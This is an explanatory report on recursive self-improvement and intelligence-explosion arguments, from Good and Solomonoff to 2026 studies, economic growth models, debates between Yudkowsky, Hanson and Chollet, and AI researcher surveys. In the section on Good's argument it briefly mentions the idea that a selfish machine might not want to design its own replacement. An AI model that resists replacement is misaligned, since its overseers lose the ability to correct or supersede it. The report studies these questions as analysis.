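# Computer Scientists' Expectations of Recursive Self-Improvement and an Intelligence Explosion

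## What recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a possible result, in which AI progress accelerates so sharply that years of progress happen in months. The British mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Both ideas were speculative for decades, but AI companies now include them in their plans because AI systems do a large part of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems produce most of the code inside those companies. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua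 Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

People mean different things by both terms, so two researchers can accept the same facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

### How developers improve an AI system

A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network by giving it examples or tasks and adjusting those numbers to correct its output. They can improve the system by changing the algorithms (the network's design and training method), the data, or the amount of computing power (compute).

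Better algorithms can substitute for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by that factor. This measure covers only one low level of ability, and efficiency gains may differ for the largest models.

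Chan and colleagues classify algorithms, data, code and research processes as software, and the quality and number of chips as hardware. A developer can use a software improvement almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. People did all of this until a few years ago, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of it. By September 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving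 AI*. Agent-workdays measure effort, though, and are a poor guide to the worth of the result. At Anthropic, people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

AI companies use training compute to build models, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models for customers or for their own research agents. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with just under 10 per cent going to the final training runs of released models. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so a chip shortage may first limit how many ideas a company can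 test. Inference is also a large expense. Epoch AI, the research group that published this analysis, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference.

### The loop

Chan and colleagues describe the loop in two steps. AI systems enlarge the workforce that does AI research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The first step increases effective research labour (E), which is the combined research work of humans and AI, measured in units of human researchers.

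A rough calculation in the same article suggests that OpenAI could run 20 million AI systems working as researchers. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and an AI system uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Allowing for a factor of ten either way gives a range from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ. The calculation assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers at today's running costs, and that OpenAI uses all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers.

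Small steps of recursive self-improvement have already happened. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that perform a model's arithmetic on the chips. Its kernel work, including these rewrites, cut the cost of serving the company's models by 20 per cent, so the same chips can do 25 per cent more work, including research. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts its output, which made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Such gains let a company run more AI researchers but don't make each one more capable, which would require AI to improve how models are trained.

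The generation time is the time one cycle of self-improvement takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) borrows the term from the study of populations and epidemics. Generation times range from seconds for an agent that redesigns the software around itself, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new kind of chip-making machinery. Some improvements never complete the cycle. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "operational closure" for the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development process. A highly autonomous laboratory whose outputs fail evaluation can have lower closure than one full of people who check and adopt AI-made contributions efficiently.

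### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means that AI systems' abilities feed back in some way into improving AI systems, but people disagree about how strong or how autonomous that feedback must be. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, have categorized these disagreements.

In its loosest usage, RSI means any feedback. METR attributes this usage to Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others. Ord adopts it deliberately, and includes cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon stop. By this standard, RSI has begun, and GPT-5.6 Sol's kernels are an example. But almost any technology would then qualify. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips.

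The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. By this definition, nobody can say whether RSI is under way without measuring how the pace of progress changes over time.

In Anthropic's account, RSI requires a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", which the company writes has not happened yet. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of that account, has also allowed a weaker sense. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes him contrasting this "maximalist" version with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories accelerates and the gains compound.

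Autonomy and acceleration can occur separately. Progress at a fully automated laboratory would slow if each discovery made the next one much harder to find, and progress at a laboratory that still employed people could speed up if they delayed little of the work. A definition that treats the two as one assumes that they occur together, which only evidence can show.

Writers also disagree about what "self" means. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that Yudkowsky in 2008 meant an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, not AI systems doing AI research. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the first "hard RSI" and the second "easy RSI". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from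 open-ended RSI, in which it also changes the test or the process by which it improves. They surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study the bounded kind, with people auditing the results.

From here on, RSI is used broadly to mean AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then help more. Where an author requires stronger feedback or more autonomy, that is noted. Because of the confusion over RSI, Cunningham and colleagues adopted a more precise term for the strength of the feedback, "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

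### What counts as an intelligence explosion

Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. His description does not specify how fast this would happen. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it mathematically, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

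These definitions differ widely. At ten times today's pace, a year of progress would take about five weeks, which Chan and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion but which falls far short of Cunningham and colleagues' definition. A speed-up of this size need not change the shape of the progress curve. Ord gives the example of AI research following the same course it would with only human researchers, but ten times as fast, which would deliver a decade of progress every year.

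In some models, the equations reach infinity on a certain date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real intelligence to become infinite, and he takes such a result as a sign that some limit outside the model must apply before then. The model can still describe the years before that date well.

Below, "intelligence explosion" means years of progress compressed into months or less, and growth to infinity has a separate name. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and methods alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for such an explosion, but it is not sufficient, because progress could speed up a little and then stall. Explosive economic growth is a different concept and means that the output of the whole economy grows at least about ten times faster than it does today. AI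 could improve very fast at AI research while the rest of the economy changed slowly.

### Three kinds of growth

Successive doubling times show the difference between fast growth and growth to infinity. Suppose A keeps doubling, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Growth | First four doubling times (months) | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 100 doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
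| Exponential | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months | 50 years | No limit |
| Ever faster, never infinite | 6, 3, 2, 1.5 | 12.5 months | About 31 months | No limit |
| Infinite in finite time | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11.25 months | Just under 12 months | 12 months |

In the middle row, the nth doubling takes 6/n months. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no upper limit. Doublings three and four together take 3.5 months, doublings five to eight take about 3.8, and each later group, twice as large as the one before, also takes more than three months. A is therefore finite at every date. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so each uses up half the time left before month 12, and the curve becomes vertical there.

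In Ord's equations, growth is exponential when the rate of improvement is proportional to A. A rate proportional to A log A gives growth close to the middle row, and a rate proportional to A² gives the bottom row. Cunningham's collection quotes the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2019 had already called growth rates that rise without bound but stay finite a "Type I" growth explosion, and infinite output in finite time "Type II". Researchers cannot reliably distinguish the two types from early data, since both faster rows begin 6, 3. Ord stresses that returns measured over a limited period never prove which course a process will take. Ord's own test uses generation times. If a trip round the loop always takes at least some minimum time, A cannot become infinite in finite time.

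An example from Chan and colleagues shows how the two definitions of an intelligence explosion can apply to one curve. They assume that AI research is fully automated and that compute and data are not in short supply. The first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times faster than today. If the doublings continued for ever, their times would add up to about 19 months, when the equation gives infinity. Before then, while A was still finite, years of progress would already be fitting into months.

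### Elasticity and elasticity of substitution

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a pizzeria hires 1 per cent more cooks and makes 0.6 per cent more pizzas, the elasticity of pizzas with respect to cooks is 0.6. In AI research, the important elasticity is that of the rate of improvement with respect to A, counting every way a higher A raises that rate. Cunningham and colleagues show that if this elasticity is above 1 and outside inputs are fixed, A grows by a larger percentage each year, which is self-sustaining acceleration. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the percentage growth falls over time.

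The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a cost-conscious business uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Cooks are a poor replacement for ovens. Take an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a kitchen that starts in balance, with both inputs weighted equally and measured as multiples of their starting amounts. Output is then

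pizzas = 2 / (1/cooks + 1/ovens).

With the same ovens, ten times as many cooks make only 1.8 times as many pizzas, and no number of cooks can more than double the original output. The scarce input limits output in this way whenever the elasticity of substitution is below 1. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, as with two brands of flour, there is no such limit.

A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole process however abundant the other inputs become. In an AI company, experimental compute may limit research progress no matter how many research agents the company runs. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour, data, training compute and inference compute as possible bottlenecks.

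## The argument from first principles

For decades, the case for an intelligence explosion rested on reasoning alone, because no machine could do AI research. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument in three sentences. Later writers added numbers, definitions and missing premises. Most of the dispute since then has been about how much each improvement would contribute to the next.

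### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an explosion "will clearly occur" at that point. The famous version comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, part of a volume that many references date to 1966. It has four steps:

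1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 only defines a term and leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine. Good expected one by 2000, containing vast artificial neural circuitry. Step 2 is hard to deny. Step 3 has a small gap, because the argument requires machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself, and a machine better than people can build might fall short of that. The philosopher David Chalmers fills the gap in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then human designers can reach its level, and a machine that designs better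 than they do can design a better one.

Step 4 does not follow from the first three. Step 3 covers one machine and one successor, while an explosion requires a long series of successors arriving at an increasing pace. If every machine designs a better one but each design takes twice as long as the last, the first three steps hold and yet progress slows. The gains could also shrink until they hardly matter.

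Good also inferred what would happen from what a machine could do. But a few years earlier, Good (1962) had noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and had proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

### Doublings that shorten

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff turned the loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reasoned that computer scientists make computing cheaper, and that cheaper computing buys more machines able to do computer science. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, as a multiple of the original human community. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, as a multiple of its starting value. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community.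 Then

yearly growth of c = R × x

yearly proportional growth of x = 0.173 × c.

The figure 0.173 makes x double every four years while c stays at 1, which was Solomonoff's estimate of the normal rate. Together the equations give

yearly growth of c = R + 0.087 × (c² − 1).

Because c appears squared, a larger community grows by a larger percentage each year, and c reaches infinity at a definite time. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community (R = 1), 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending, and 21.51 years with a hundredth. An exact solution shortens each figure by about a tenth of a year. In the 11-year case, the community takes 5.3 years to double the first time, then 2.8, 1.4 and 0.7 years for the next three doublings. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before c becomes infinite.

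Solomonoff thought the 11-year case was affordable. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If prices kept halving every four years, the same machines would cost about $100 million in 2025, and $10 million a year would buy a tenth of them. The 11-year case would then start in 2025 and reach the infinite point around 2036, provided that someone had found the necessary software.

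Like Ord, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. But he thought hundredfold growth was very likely within the 11 years, and he compared the result to relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, lasers and digital computers all arriving in one year.

The acceleration comes from one assumption, that a research community of fixed size keeps making computing cheaper by the same percentage every year, however much progress it has already made. Solomonoff acknowledged that this would eventually require technologies nobody had discovered, for which "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

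Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in a 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes. It supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling also doubles their working speed. Successive doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. The argument has the same weakness as Solomonoff's calculation, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

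A researcher can be faster without being smarter, so Chalmers separates a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word "singularity" for these ideas, cared mainly about smarter minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the software to take many false starts, so that hardware would be well ahead of the human brain before a self-aware machine appeared. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. He quoted Good to explain the mechanism.

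### Whether the gains keep up

Chalmers restates the argument with explicit premises. He defines AI as machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and AI+ as intelligence above that of the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each claim with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages of resources and decisions not to go ahead. He thinks such decisions are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

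AI can lead to AI+ only if the AI was built by a method that can be extended. Programmers can improve a program or a learning algorithm. Brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, may not be extendible in this way, because a more exact copy of a brain is not a smarter one. Chalmers thought that emulated brains would still help people find a method that can be extended.

The move from AI+ to AI++ is Good's step 4. Chalmers says it needs a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument is compatible with both steady and shrinking gains. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never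 rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

Proportionate gains don't guarantee fast growth, either. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential but can still be slow. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest and never makes its owner unimaginably rich. Chalmers therefore needs the further premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so that later generations arrive sooner.

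The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains become equal steps, so the thesis can hold on one measure and fail on another. Chalmers accepts that the argument means something only for measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence. He also offers a version that does not use the concept of intelligence. For example, if better programmers can build proportionately better programmers, and people can start the series, then programming ability explodes, and so does any other ability that reliably rises with it. That might include scientific ability but not wisdom or happiness.

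As evidence for the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He writes that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects on two grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024). The example comes from the first days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it isn't evidence about the hundredth generation. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. Both objections are sound and leave the thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false.

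Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the question as one about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to make itself larger, faster or better designed, which lets it do more thinking. The outcome depends on how much additional thinking it gains from the thinking it invests. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron leads. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

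Fermi's pile had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the small share of neutrons that are released late. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k from prompt neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast, because each generation would have been shorter. He cautioned that uranium is no evidence about minds, but the pile shows why predicting the speed of growth requires estimating both the return per generation and the generation time.

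He then sketches three positions:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most problems have so many possible solutions that a linear improvement requires exponentially more computing. If a million units of thought buy six units of improvement on such a curve, reinvesting the six brings the total to about 6.000003.
- In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI raises the growth rate gradually.
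- In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. An AI rewrites its own software or obtains more hardware without waiting for anybody to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third position is human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so bigger gains in thinking did not need exponentially more natural selection. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and evolution's difficulties may differ from an engineer's. He also cites computer chess, where giving the same program exponentially more computing power raised its playing strength only linearly, although better algorithms helped too. None of this determines k for AI research, and Yudkowsky presents the size of the return as an open problem.

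### One machine or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky about this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, collected the posts, along with a transcript of a second debate that they held in person in 2011. ("Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

Hanson argues against what he calls a local explosion. In his description, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in AI architecture, and use it to pull far ahead. Hanson doubts that such big innovations exist. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he suggests that even the intelligence of insects is largely an ability to do many small things robustly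 in complicated surroundings. If intelligence in general is like that, it improves through many small innovations, made by many firms that sell to and copy from one another, and no single project contributes more than a small part.

Yudkowsky replies that past growth is a poor guide. Agriculture, science and computers all made people more capable, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge a brain, speed up its neurons or rewrite its basic algorithms, as he thinks an AI could. He also doubts that the number of minds matters as much as Hanson thinks. His evidence is a 1999 chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters, which suggests to him that human brains combine badly when they can only talk to each other.

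So far, the world has matched neither picture very well. GPT-5.6 Sol's improvements to the kernels and the drafting model are small innovations of the kind Hanson had in mind. But they happened inside one company, which could in principle run millions of AI researchers and is far from a small team with tiny resources. Even if Hanson's objection is right, years of AI progress could fit into months across a whole industry, without any one system overtaking the rest. Hanson himself has proposed that machine intelligence could lead to a world economy that doubles every month to every year. His argument is more about who would own an explosion and how much warning others would get than about whether one could happen.

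### Dependence on the surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, rejected the idea outright in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.)

Chollet argues that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together, so no one can increase it by changing the brain alone. He also argues that intelligence is always specialised, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains only a small, orderly fraction of those problems. A simple rule that predicts coin tosses from the frequencies so far will learn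 any bias a coin has, and loses very little if the coin is fair. People do better still because they also notice patterns such as alternating heads and tails. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods can be more general than others in the real world, and that the theorem sets no useful limit on AI.

Chollet also argues that if limited brainpower were what held us back, the people with the highest IQs would solve problems that nobody else could, and mostly they don't. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* episode, he says that Einstein would have remained a patent clerk if he had not met the right problem at the right time. Yudkowsky replies that human brains vary very little compared with what is possible. The cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that people can't. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go from nothing in three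 days and surpassed all that generations of human players had worked out together.

The example supports Yudkowsky's narrow point that the range of human ability sets no ceiling, but it applies less well to AI research. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, each taking very little time and computing power, and the rules determine who won. Testing a research idea requires an experiment, which takes time and chips. The reply therefore doesn't answer this version of Chollet's point about dependence on the environment. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, and "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. A gain in intelligence need not bring an equal gain in techne.

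*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) applies the objection to current AI research agents. These agents are usually copies of one model with the same training, and a closed loop of them tends to converge on the same ideas. The objection is strongest when the loop receives no outside information. AI companies run experiments whose results can contradict the agents' ideas, although a person or an AI system still has to judge which results matter.

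Chollet's most important argument is about science. On the podcast he calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", and science does lead to better instruments and computers, which speed up science, but he sees no explosion. He argues that science consumes exponentially growing resources and produces roughly linear progress, because each improvement in one part of the system exposes a bottleneck in another, and because early researchers take the easy discoveries. He relies partly on work by the scientist Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of discoveries made over more than a century and found that the ratings stayed fairly flat.

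Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially despite countless bottlenecks, because people find ways round them. He also argues that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with access only to computers, he would expect AI to advance about fifty times faster, even after allowing for slow experiments, though the figure of fifty is a guess. He broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science and blames human bureaucracies. This is the weakest part of his reply, since he gives no evidence that bureaucracies are the cause.

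A better answer is that science got its exponentially growing resources from a growing population and economy, and only partly from its own discoveries. If AI research were automated, its discoveries would themselves add researchers within months. Linear progress in science therefore doesn't imply linear progress in AI, but it does imply that AI progress would speed up only if researchers were added faster than the problems got harder.

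### Whether acceleration can last

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumptions about growth. The hypothesis he rejects requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. As a warning, he cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and predicted an infinite population in 2026, but population growth slowed.

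Thorstad's reasons for expecting AI to slow down as well begin with a comparison between research and fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones left are deeper and warier. He argues that AI researchers can't escape this, because the difficulty comes from the pond and not from the fisherman. He is right about output per researcher, but total output also depends on the number of researchers, and in a self-improvement loop each advance makes more of them possible. His own example of chips shows both effects. Researchers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, while the research needed for it rose about eighteenfold.

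That history does weaken one argument for an explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. He supposed that steady effort had been doubling the power of AI systems every 18 months. If so, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to the systems' power, and once the systems also supply the effort, their power reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad points out that the effort grew enormously, so the doublings don't show that progress was getting easier. The same correction applies to Solomonoff, who assumed that a research community of constant size would keep halving the price of computing.

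Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and one-tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. This is a serious obstacle to a hypothesis that needs gains of many orders of magnitude, but not to an intelligence explosion in the weaker sense of years of progress in months, for which a tenfold speed-up is enough.

Physical limits raise a similar question of scale. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and energy and factories cost money. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently stopped near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Yudkowsky makes the same point by analogy with a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a fireproof suit to protect against. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but unless they are close, we can infer little from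 them about the growth that would come first.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought at best linear improvement. Whether improvement looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each additional 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in that ratio. For AI research, the useful scale is the rate at which a system finds improvements, not Elo or IQ, and chess results can't be converted into that rate.

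### How much depends on the returns

Reasoning can establish that a self-improvement loop is possible. Designing AI is a task, machines can do tasks, and none of the critics found a contradiction in a machine doing this one. This argument leaves open how strong the loop would be, and Solomonoff's equations can show why.

Solomonoff assumed that every doubling of computing power per dollar takes the same amount of research as the last. If his spending stays at a tenth, as in the 11-year case, but each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, growth no longer becomes infinite, and the research community settles into doubling about every five years. If each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, the community still grows, but at a falling percentage rate. If each doubling takes more research than the last, but less than twice as much, growth still becomes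 infinite, but later than he calculated.

All of these cases satisfy the first three steps of Good's argument. They differ in one number, which Good, Solomonoff and Chalmers could not measure. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and researchers who now work on such systems still disagree about this. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

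## What AI researchers say when asked

AI researchers may have seen evidence in their work of how strong the self-improvement loop is, a question that reasoning alone leaves open. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Others have interviewed fewer researchers at greater length, and in 2026 several of the field's best-known scientists published their own expectations.

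### Surveys of published authors

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 survey waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2022 they wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. In 2023 they expanded the survey to six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. To keep the survey short, they put most questions to a random part of the sample, so only 299 people in 2023 answered the main question about an intelligence explosion. The paper's 2024 preprint gives 386 answers to that question for 2022 and 232 for 2016.

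The researchers asked respondents how likely it was that a particular argument was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The 2016 answers below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 answers from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

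| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be right, and about half thought it was unlikely to be. The median answer was "about even" in all three surveys, though in 2023 it was near the bottom of that range.

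The wording makes these answers hard to interpret. The argument's conclusion is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, so someone who thinks this is possible but unlikely might reasonably rate the argument high or low. Its premise is also much broader than the automation of AI research, because it has AI doing nearly all research and development in every field, including medicine and manufacturing.

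Grace and her co-authors asked two other random groups clearer questions. Both questions assumed that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. One group estimated the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The other group estimated the chance that machines would then be vastly better than people at every profession, and the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. Grace and her colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The typical respondent did, however, think a dramatic acceleration was likely within thirty years, though unlikely within two.

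Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median answers to all three questions about an intelligence explosion stayed the same. The new systems apparently led many researchers to expect capable machines sooner, but did not change their views on how such machines would affect the pace of research.

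In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents reported that their own area had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17 per cent that it had advanced faster in the first half. But funding, computing power and the number of researchers grew over those years, so the answers are not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

### How far to trust the survey

Only 15 per cent of the people invited to take the survey responded, and they might differ from those who did not. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the resulting bias is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. About one in ten reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also found that respondents who had thought little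 or very little about those effects gave the same median estimate of the risk of human extinction as everyone else, 5 per cent. This comparison concerns extinction, so it supports the answers about an intelligence explosion only indirectly.

Because the respondents had no special interest in the question, enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the results, but few respondents had studied it closely. Their forecasts also changed greatly with the wording. They put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when asked to name a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when asked to give a probability for a given year. The date they gave was 2047 for the automation of all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

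The answers are also old. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, but by 2026 the best could complete tasks that take hours or days. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents a more recent survey of AI experts on when human-level AI might arrive, what might block it and how it would affect society. Those subjects overlap with an intelligence explosion, but a person can expect human-level AI soon and still expect research to speed up only gradually afterwards.

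### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. Nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

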